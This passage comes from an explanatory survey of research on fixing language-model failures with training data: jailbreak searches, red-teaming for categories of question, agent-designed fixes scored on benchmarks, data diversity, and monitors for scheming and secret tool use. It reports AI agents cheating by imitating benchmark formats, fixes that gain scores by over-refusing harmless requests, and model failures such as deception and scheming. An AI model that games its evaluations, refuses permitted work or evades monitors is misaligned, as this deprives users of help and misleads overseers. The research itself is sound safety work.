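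The final test also used ordinary sampling, a weaker search than the researchers' own method. A second round of their method would have been the equivalent of step 4 and would probably have found more failures. Changing the prompts can expose still more. With another model, Qwen3-32B, their method found harmful answers to 43% of prompts, and to all of them after the researchers added a short phrase to each.

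### How many attacks a repair needs

Searching for failures takes computing time, so it matters how many a repair needs. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question for models that send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Their method retrains only the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often. They found that 25% to 50% of the available attack samples were enough for an effective repair.

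A quarter of the data may not be enough for other data sets. The attacks here came from three published methods, each of which applies one trick to many requests, so later samples probably added little. The number of tricks mattered much more than the number of samples. The next table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for OLMoE, a small open model, on harmful requests that were not in its training data.

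| Attacks used in training | Scrambled text | Nested fiction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 75 | 80 |
| Scrambled text | 0 | 70 | 82 |
| Nested fiction | 56 | 1 | 78 |
| Persuasion | 45 | 46 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Training on one attack method nearly eliminated that method's successes, even on new requests, but left most of the other attacks working. Training on the mixture protected against all three methods, but the mixture included all three, so the last row does not show how the model would handle a fourth.

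Training on more attack methods also increased over-refusal in a larger model, Qwen3-30B. It refused 5% of harmless prompts that look harmful before training, 9% to 16% after training on one method, and 24% after training on all three.

Liang and colleagues also designed a new attack against their own repair, which searches for text that makes the model comply while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE and 12% after the repair. Another copy, with every part fine-tuned in the usual way, had stopped at least 99% of the three known attacks, but the new attack succeeded against it 60% of the time. This was only one new attack on one small model, but ordinary fine-tuning again looked nearly perfect until someone searched for new attacks.

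### Searching for kinds of question

An optimized attack may be a string of text that no ordinary user would type. A developer who worries about normal use needs to know which kinds of question lead to failures. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for these categories, which they write in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

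Rare categories of questions matter because popular chatbots answer so many questions. Suppose one question in 100,000 falls into a category on which the model fails 30% of the time. A fixed test of 1,000 typical questions has about a 1% chance of including even one from that category. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 300 bad answers in that category each day.

To keep the categories realistic, Rahn and colleagues started from 1.4 million questions that people had put to chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each question by ten attributes, such as its tone, topic or format. The researchers then trained one small model to propose categories and another to write questions that fit a given category. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", a separate model scored how badly an answer broke the principle. A category's score is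 the average over 16 questions.

The search for further failures used two methods. The first applies reinforcement learning to the model that proposes categories of questions, rewarding it for categories that draw bad answers. Only that model learns, so the questions within a category stay natural and varied. The second keeps a list of the five worst cases found so far and has a strong language model describe what they have in common. It then tries questions that share only some of those attributes, along with questions from random categories, and updates the list. Varying the attributes helps show which ones cause the bad answers.

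In every setting tested, with about 100,000 questions to the target model, both searches were better than random sampling at finding categories where the model behaves badly. Reinforcement learning usually did slightly better, but the other method needed fewer questions to do well. The scores have no natural unit, so they can be used to compare the searches but don't measure how often a model misbehaves.

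Many of the worst categories at first contained questions that openly asked for bad behavior. The researchers added a filter against these, and some surprising failures remained:

- Llama-3.1-8B often said that AI would come to rule humanity when a user asked for a long-range timeline of technology.
- GPT-4.1 Mini recommended homemade weapons and lockpicks in lists of prison survival items.
- Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival.

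The attributes work together. In Rahn and colleagues' summary of the study, the timeline question was far more likely to produce claims about AI rule when it was in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect that training on separate data sets gives models such accidental associations. The poisoned fish recipes in the study by Dubiński and colleagues had a similar effect.

A category is also a convenient starting point for a fix, because the model that writes questions for the search could write training prompts too. Rahn and colleagues propose this but leave it for future work, so it is unknown whether the training would fix a whole category or just move the failures to a neighboring one. Their search also uses only the first message of each conversation. The leap-year failure begins with the user's second message, so finding it would require searching whole conversations.

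## One benchmark or several as the target of a fix

Developers who expand a seed example into a training set usually try many data sets and settings, score each version of the model and keep the best. The tests they use for choosing therefore also shape the final model. These tests are the *target* of the fix. The target is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Even a varied training set can give a narrow fix if the developer picked it from 150 candidates by its score on a single benchmark.

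In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported experiments that changed the target and left the choice of training data open.

### Agents that propose fixes

For each of ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and its data, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received its scores. It then planned its next attempt using its own results and those of the other four. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

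The agents knew which benchmarks counted and what each one measured, but they never saw a test example. They could not train on benchmark data or have a larger model write examples, so most of the training answers came from the model being fixed. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code for every method before training began.

A later check of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of the methods. Ten of those used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, much like Anthropic's near-copies of the blackmail test. None of the ten ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. However, the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so some of the permitted data may also resemble the tests.

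### Headroom closed

Benchmarks start from different scores, so Chen and colleagues converted each result into *headroom closed*, the share of the distance to a perfect score that training covers:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the fix, and the optimum is 1. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed 50% of its headroom, and one that drops from 0.4 to 0.34 has closed −10%.

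Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. For n benchmarks, this is the nth root of the product:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. The table compares three invented fixes, with headroom closed in percent.

| Fix | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
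|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Narrow | 90 | 5 | 5 | 33 | 13 |
| Narrow, with one loss | 95 | 10 | −5 | 33 | 0 |

The two narrow fixes score slightly higher on the ordinary average, but the broad fix scores far higher on the geometric mean. With the geometric mean, a gain of the same number of percentage points also counts most on the weakest benchmark. Raising one result in the second row from 5% to 10% increases the geometric mean by about a quarter, while raising the 90% to 95% increases it by less than 2%.

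Targeting several benchmarks rewards more breadth when the benchmarks differ more. The jailbreak benchmarks covered three kinds of attack: adding a string of text to the request, having the model play a role, and rewording the request. The three deception benchmarks all came from one collection, MASK.

### Results with several benchmarks

The agents made progress on every failure. The best method closed 26% of the headroom on sycophancy, 67% on jailbreaks, 82% on deception and 96% on reward hacking. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the highest of many noisy scores, about 150 for most failures.

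For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on this held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The held-out benchmark used new scenarios, a different data set or a different format, but it always tested the same mechanism. For example, Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so neither could serve as the held-out test for the other. The results show that a fix can spread within one mechanism, but not whether it can reach a related one.

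The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a different final test. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion weights.

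A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. For two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different places in the ranking. Lower ratings mean safer behavior.

| Method | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Top | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may already have been close to the safest behavior they could learn. Eight methods are too few to tell which explanation is right.

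The fixes also lowered scores on tests of general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused clear damage, but their check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell for all ten fixes, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward hacking fix also lost 10 points on grade-school math. A developer would not want to ship a model with losses of this size.

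### What happens with one benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers ran one team on prompt injection with a single benchmark as its target. They then scored the winning method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Seen by the agents | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Yes, as the target | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | No | −11.9% |
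| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

With all three usual targets, the best method had a geometric mean of 79%. The method found with only one target would have scored zero, because it made the model worse at resisting extraction attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents had found something specific to one benchmark.

The last row, which the paper's discussion leaves out, complicates this conclusion. InjecAgent places the instructions in the output of an agent's tool. This changes both the subject and the format, yet the fix worked almost as well there as on its target. One possible reason is that both benchmarks hide instructions in material the model is asked to process, whereas Tensor Trust comes from an online game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password or granting access. If this explanation is right, the fix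 was broad in format but narrow in the kind of attack, and a developer with only the first score could not have known either of these things.

The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same small model, Phi-4-mini, and each team had a different benchmark as its only target. The table gives the result of the median agent's best method.

| Target | Headroom closed on the target |
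|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then scored each team's winner on three measures it had not been trained to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, with one measure rising and two falling.

That average combines different kinds of measures. Chen and colleagues explain that two are attack benchmarks and the third is the share of harmless prompts the model answers, so a model that resists more attacks but refuses more harmless requests could average out near zero. However, two of the three measures fell, so at least one attack benchmark did, which means the winners did not become more resistant in general.

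Agents with a single target also gained a lot by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, far below the 58% the check required.

### Why choosing by one score narrows a fix

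A simple model shows how this can happen even when the training data are varied. Suppose a candidate's gain on a benchmark is the sum of a general improvement, which would appear on any benchmark for that failure, and an effect specific to that benchmark. Across candidates, the general part has variance τ² and the specific part has variance σ². If the developer picks the candidate with the best average over n benchmarks, the share of its lead that is general is, on average,

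$$\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the general and specific parts have equal variance, the share is 50% with one benchmark and 80% with four. When the specific part has ten times the variance of the general part, the share is about 9% with one benchmark and 29% with four. The jailbreak results look more like the second case.

The formula assumes that the specific effects are unrelated, so two benchmarks built around the same trick count for little more than one. It also assumes a single round of selection, but the agents used each score to design their next method, which gave them many chances to fit the peculiarities of the target.

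A developer repairing the leap-year chatbot faces the same problem. If the only test is a set of facts followed by "Are you sure?", the developer could train on 50 categories of pressure and still keep whichever version handles that one phrase best. Adding a test in which the user claims expertise, and another in which the user is right, would change which version the developer keeps, even if the training sets stayed the same.

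### Narrow facts, varied kinds of example

By contrast, parts of the training data for the winning deception method were quite repetitive. Many of its 2,000 to 2,600 examples relied on a list of 50 common facts: 16 capitals, 10 chemical symbols, 8 currencies, 8 official languages and 8 continents. The agent also took 280 open questions from a public collection and had the model answer them.

There were several kinds of example. Some prompts pressured the model to deny something it knew, and some asked it to continue a passage containing a false statement. Others gave it the same passage with a true statement, so the two differed only in whether the model should correct the text or accept it. Another group added harmless formatting instructions, because a model trained only to resist added text might ignore those too.

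The agents used such pairs in 55% of all methods, templates in 94%, and the model's own answers in 74%. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers to prompts without pressure, an approach the agents took from Wei and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues estimated the training-set size of 1,449 methods and found that, for a given failure, higher-scoring methods generally had no more examples than lower-scoring ones. Typical sizes ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Power seeking was the clearest exception, with an average of 286 examples in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods and 530 in the highest.

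This comparison cannot show what would happen if a developer added data to one fixed method, because the agents working on a given failure mostly used training sets of similar size and their methods differed in many other ways. It does suggest that the agents found better fixes by changing what the examples contained or how the model learned from them, and seldom by writing more examples.

Starting the agents from different ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers ran seven teams in which each of the five agents received a different idea from a human researcher, seven in which all five shared one idea, and seven with no human idea. The teams with five ideas began with a wider range of methods, but lost that wider range within about 20 proposals and ended no better than the others. All the teams had the same target, and they settled on similar methods.

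### Training a model to match itself

Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues used it to test how much training data alone could help. They reran the search on Qwen3.5-2B with limits on what the agents could do. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the only method, the best result closed 6.0% of the headroom using unaltered public data and 4.5% when the agents could write or generate any data. Adding self-distillation raised the best result to 18.7%. Agents without these limits reached 26.4%.

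*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, so no stronger model is involved. To repair the leap-year chatbot, a developer could show the teacher only the question about 1900 and the student the same question followed by the user's objection. Training would then push the student to answer as if the user had not objected.

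The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives the next word w a probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), then

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "no" a probability of 90% and "yes" 10%, while the student, after the objection, gives them 40% and 60%. The divergence is then about 0.55, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. SFT on the answer "no" would keep pushing the student's probability of "no" toward 100%. Self-distillation restores the confidence the model had before the objection, which probably disturbs its other behavior less. The agents could also apply the same penalty to ordinary prompts, to keep the model close to its original answers.

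Chen and colleagues say that SFT cannot express this, whatever data it has. That is too strong for the version above. If the student trains on words drawn at random from the teacher, its average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[-\log q(w)\big] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where H(p) depends only on the teacher. Minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the divergence, so SFT on enough of the teacher's answers would teach the same lesson. It would need many answers to each prompt, though, and the agents had only about half an hour of training per method. The advantage of self-distillation may therefore be that each example carries more information. It also depends on pairing a prompt that contains pressure with one that does not, which is itself a choice about data.

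The scores on the separate benchmarks show where the gains came from. Each score is the percentage of headroom that the best method under a given rule closed. Chen and colleagues report the scores for feedback and personal disputes. The suggested-answer scores are calculated from the other figures, assuming that the overall score is the geometric mean of these three benchmarks.

| Allowed methods | Feedback on a user's work | Personal disputes | Suggested answers | Overall |
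|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, unaltered public data | 41.0 | 1.5 | about 4 | 6.0 |
| SFT, any data | 37.0 | 1.1 | about 2 | 4.5 |
| SFT and self-distillation, any data | 61.9 | 12.9 | about 8 | 18.7 |
| No such limits | 67.7 | 33.3 | about 8 | 26.4 |

SFT alone helped a fair amount with one kind of sycophancy and almost not at all with the other two. The overall score is a geometric mean, which magnifies this difference. The unrestricted search scored almost six times as high as SFT with any data, but on an ordinary average it would have scored less than three times as high, at about 36% against 13%. Even the best method made little progress on suggested answers, the benchmark closest to the leap-year failure.

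Most of the unrestricted methods also used *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. The winning method steered the teacher away from sycophancy and then trained the student to match the steered teacher.

Each row comes from a single search, and the researchers did not run the held-out benchmark or the audit on these methods. In a related set of sycophancy searches, repeating the same search could change the result by more than the differences they were trying to measure. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be due to chance. The gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is more convincing, but it covers one failure in one small model. The winning deception method used plain SFT and closed 82% of the headroom, so well-designed data can be enough for some failures.

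### Ten failures in one target

A fix for one failure can make another worse, and a target that covers only the first would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long searches on larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with a Petri audit of ten kinds of harm as the target. A plain geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten failed to improve, so they used the geometric mean over the kinds that did improve, multiplied by the share of the ten that improved. A method that closes 50% of the headroom on one kind of harm and none on the others scores 5%.

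The best accepted versions scored 21.6% for GLM and 38.7% for Qwen. Trade-offs between the ten kinds were small. Of the 340 scored versions of GLM, 116 improved on all ten kinds, as did 141 of the 227 scored versions of Qwen.

The main trade-off was with helpfulness. The researchers rejected 73 versions of GLM, 69 of them for refusing too much. They also rejected 90 versions of Qwen, 84 of them at least partly for the same reason. The table compares the best accepted version of GLM with the highest-scoring rejected one. Except in the last row, the figures are percentages of headroom closed.

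| | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4 | 43.2 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7 | 64.5 |
| Deception | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| Child safety | 37.8 | 30.9 |
| Over-refusal rating (1 to 10, lower is better) | 1.05 | 1.87 |

The rejected version scored better on nine of the ten kinds of harm, so refusing more was the easiest way to raise almost every score. A developer without an over-refusal check would have chosen that version.

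The over-refusal check was fairly easy to pass. The judge rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations it rated for harm, and the researchers did not use a separate set of harmless prompts. An audit designed to provoke harm may contain few harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, so the accepted models may refuse more ordinary requests than their ratings suggest.

### A fix for a near-frontier model

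The researchers had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had already received some training on safety data, but not most of the safety training that Anthropic gave the released model. The target was again a Petri audit covering ten failures, with limits on over-refusal and evaluation awareness. To save time, the researchers let the agents change only the training data.

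The best data set after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect audit score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic describes the data set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production safety training, but that training has to cover far more than ten failures, so the amounts of data are not really comparable.

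Data alone did much more here than in the sycophancy experiment. The early Opus 4.8 was far more capable and had already seen safety examples, so a small data set may have needed only to strengthen behavior the model had partly learned, as with the single example in *Safety at One Shot*. A broad target may also have helped, since the agents had to find data that worked for all ten failures.

The comparison with the released model is biased toward the repaired one, because the agents used the same audit to choose the data set and to report its score. The prompt injection and jailbreak experiments show how misleading a score on the target can be, although an audit of ten failures is a much broader target than a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not report a separate held-out test for this model or check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

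## How alike machine-written variants are

Language models that write training examples tend to settle on the same few ideas, as the agents did in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. A developer who asks a generator model for a thousand new versions of the leap-year conversation may get a thousand in which a polite user objects in one sentence, reads the explanation and thanks the chatbot.

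The generator usually writes each example in a separate session, without seeing the others. If one plot has a probability of 40%, about 400 of 1,000 drafts will follow it. A plot with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Anthropic's list of forbidden names, described earlier, addresses one effect of this.

### Similar answers within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this repetition on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The study collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models and describes 25 of the models in detail. It converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are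 unrelated.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but part of that gap exists because answers to the same request share a subject. Jiang and colleagues did not collect 50 human answers to each request, so it is unclear how much of the 0.8 comes from the shared subject.

The 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, which formed two main groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Rewording a request did not prevent such overlaps.

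More randomness helped only a little. When the researchers doubled the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and used a sampling method designed for variety, the share of cases above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output, but they could not check this. A developer who replaces one generator with another may therefore get much the same examples.

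Filtering drafts with automatic judges could narrow the data further. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that judges' scores matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Discarding low-scoring drafts might therefore remove good examples because they are unusual, though the study did not test this.

### Where the repetition begins

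Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the repetition begins in the *base model*, the initial version of a chatbot, which has only learned to continue ordinary text. Many researchers instead blame the training that follows, which begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Four open models answered the same 100 requests after each stage of training. The answers were already very alike after SFT, with similarity above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages raised it only slightly.

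The researchers then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, which included time, so they taught the model only the format. The model still had a favorite image for most topics. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers, depending on the topic, when it was already the model's favorite, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth choice. Metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, although the test prompt was identical to the training prompt.

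The model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies, less than 1% of the training set, so Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning can amplify a model's habits but cannot introduce new ones. The experiment does suggest that a single example may leave no trace if the model assigns it a very low probability. That matters to a developer who hopes that a few rare cases will broaden a fix.

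Given a plain sentence to complete, base models wrote varied metaphors, comparing time to a rubber band or a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before that sentence, Llama's base model chose a river 87% of the time, and two other base models chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. So the habit of favoring one metaphor exists before any chat training, and a chatbot-like opening is enough to bring it out. But the study covers only one kind of writing and five topics, and the favorite metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the finished chatbot.

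### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count words. Huang and colleagues counted distinct runs of four words, and another common measure is the share of words that are distinct. Suppose a training set for the leap-year chatbot contains the objections "That doesn't sound correct to me" and "Hm, are you sure about this?" All 12 words are distinct, so the pair scores 100%. But both users express gentle doubt without giving a reason, and the chatbot should respond to both the same way.

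"Are you sure 1900 wasn't a leap year?" and "Are you sure 2000 wasn't a leap year?" need different replies, but only 9 of their 16 words are distinct, or 56%. By word count, the earlier pair scores well above this one, even though it adds almost nothing and this one teaches the model when to concede.

Embeddings detect similarity between objections that are worded differently. Fortier and colleagues found that the share of distinct words correlated fairly closely with embedding similarity (0.71 to 0.78). Measures based on shared phrases correlated with it less well, because two answers can express the same idea without sharing a phrase.

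Embeddings respond strongly to the subject of a text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and machine-written answers to thousands of general questions. On a 100-point scale of variety in wording, the human answers scored 89 and the machine-written ones 80. On a 0-to-1 scale of variety in meaning, they scored 0.97 and 0.95. The questions were about different things, so the answers were too, whoever wrote them. Similarly, a thousand conversations about different facts could look very varied even if every user objected in the same way.

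The *Vendi score* turns similarities into a count of effectively different items. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from the way ecologists count species. Put the similarities of n examples in an n × n table K, so that the entry in row i and column j is the similarity of examples i and j. Every example is identical to itself, so the diagonal consists of 1s. The table K/n has n eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Each one measures how much of the set lies in one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

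$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Take three examples, two of them identical and the third unrelated to both:

$$\frac{K}{3}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ 0$$

The zero adds nothing to the sum, so

$$VS=\exp\big(-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3}\big)=\exp(0.637)\approx 1.89$$

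The score is slightly below 2 because one of the two kinds is twice as common as the other. Three identical examples would score 1, and three unrelated ones would score 3. In general, a set with score v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

A generator adds little diversity by writing more answers that are similar to each other. If every pair among 50 answers has a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi score is about 3.5. With 1,000 such answers it is about 6.6, so 20 times as much text adds about three effectively different answers. Large sets also take much longer to score. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), computing time grows with the cube of the number of answers, so a set twice as large takes about eight times as long.

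The developer can define similarity so that the score measures the variety they care about. Suppose two examples have similarity 1 if they fall into the same combination of topic, pressure and format on the earlier grid, and 0 otherwise. The 1,000 paraphrases of the leap-year conversation then together score 1, and 1,000 examples spread evenly over all 60 combinations score 60.

### When style gives away the label

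Repetition is most harmful when it correlates with the right answer. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with classifiers that identified what customers wanted, such as changing a booking, from their messages to a chatbot. The result is not about safety training.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training conversations from definitions of each request. In some versions, the prompt set the topic, such as the destination or the number of travelers. In others, it set the customer's writing style, such as short keywords, slang or aggressive demands. The researchers generated 1,000 conversations for each version and trained two classifiers, one based on a small Llama model and one on a compact relative of RoBERTa. They tested the classifiers on a travel company's data and on a public collection.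 The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the prompt set | Llama, company | Llama, public | RoBERTa, company | RoBERTa, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 79.5 |
| Topic | 71.5 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Topic and style | 72.2 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 78.5 |

Varying the style worked better than varying the topic in all four columns. Varying only the topic made the RoBERTa classifier worse by 3 to 4 points, although it helped the Llama classifier. Gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

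A second experiment suggests why style matters so much. The researchers used machine-written training messages for two kinds of request and human-written ones for the rest. On those two kinds, the classifiers' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when all the training messages were machine-written. The classifiers had apparently learned to treat the generator's style as a sign of those two kinds of request, which made it a misleading clue in the terms of Joshi and He's linear model.

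Safety data can have the same flaw. Peng and colleagues trained their jailbreak filter on machine-written attacks and ordinary messages from real users, so the filter could have partly learned to recognize whether a machine wrote a message. Anthropic's later test used attacks written by people and still showed a large drop in successful attacks, so a filter trained this way can learn more than who wrote a message. A3 avoids this problem by using the same generator to write its harmful and benign prompts. But a model could still learn to behave well only on prompts in the generator's style, much as evaluation awareness can lead a model to behave well only in tests.

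The repetition may do little harm when it is spread evenly over the labels. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this on language inference, again outside safety, in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, had it write 1.8 million new sentence pairs, and trained classifiers on samples of these. They expected the classifiers to rely more on the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes.

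The expected pattern, with better scores on MultiNLI and worse ones on HANS, appeared clearly for only one of six starting models. Models trained on human-written data usually did somewhat better on HANS than those trained on synthetic data, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. This may be because complete overlap, where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, was hardly a better sign of entailment in the synthetic data than in the original. It was more than twice as common among synthetic entailment pairs (3.9% against 1.6%), but also about twice as common among the other labels. Entailment therefore made up 92% of the overlapping pairs in the synthetic data, against 90% in the original.

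Zhang and Pavlick then built a synthetic set in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on this set pushed accuracy toward zero on the HANS examples that test this shortcut. So the damage comes from the link between complete overlap and the entailment label. The generator had also learned from the human-written pairs, and a generator that starts from a single seed example could be more repetitive.

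A variety score does not always reflect this link. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used G-Vendi, a version of the Vendi score based on how each example would change a model during training. The set with varied topics scored 9.36 and the set with no instructions about topic or style scored 9.21, but the RoBERTa classifier trained on the varied-topic set performed worse. All four sets scored between 9.21 and 9.54, a narrow range for choosing among recipes.

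### More kinds of failure in a monitor's training data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety in safety data in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, but they trained monitors instead of chatbots. A monitor flags misbehavior in a conversation, much as a jailbreak filter does. Their results may not carry over to training that changes a model's own behavior.

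Feng and colleagues trained monitors on about 85,000 conversations marked safe or unsafe, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A monitor based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, then caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training set, but only 31% on average across the seven missing kinds. They report 39%, but that average includes the familiar kind.

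They then checked whether more varied training data would help, holding back one kind of failure at a time. In one setup, they trained six monitors, each with one of the other six kinds added to its data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained one monitor with all six kinds added. Both setups use the same extra examples, so any advantage for the single monitor should come from learning from all of them together. The table gives the percentage of failures each setup caught.

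| Failure held back | No extra kinds | Any of six monitors | One monitor, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Secret tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

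Learning from all the kinds together clearly helped with scheming and secret tool use. It made almost no difference for sycophancy, and the single monitor caught fewer jailbreaks than the six together. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models. In all six models, the single monitor caught more scheming, by 5 to 34 points, but fewer attempts to control the user. It caught fewer jailbreaks in five of the six. They conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

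The comparison disadvantages the single monitor because each of the six separate monitors can flag 1% of safe conversations. Together they can flag up to 6%, and allowing more false alarms catches more failures. At an equal false alarm rate, the single monitor might do better on jailbreaks too. The extra data also helped in every row compared with no extra kinds, partly because the kinds overlap. For example, most of the gain on lying about tools came from training on secret tool use.

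Feng and colleagues do not explain why scheming benefits most. One possible reason is that the assistant in their scheming conversations writes out its malicious plan before it replies, so a monitor with a general idea of bad intentions can recognize the plan. To catch a lie about a failed tool, the monitor has to compare the reply with the tool's error message, and to catch insecure code, it has to find the flaw. Training on other kinds of failure does not teach either skill.

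The researchers also tried flagging conversations that look unlike anything in the training set. They measured how far a monitor's internal activity on a conversation was from its activity on familiar safe ones. Adding this distance to the monitor's score raised the average for the seven new kinds from 31% to 38%, but it also made the monitor flag 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples reduced that to 8%.

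### Tested ways to make examples differ

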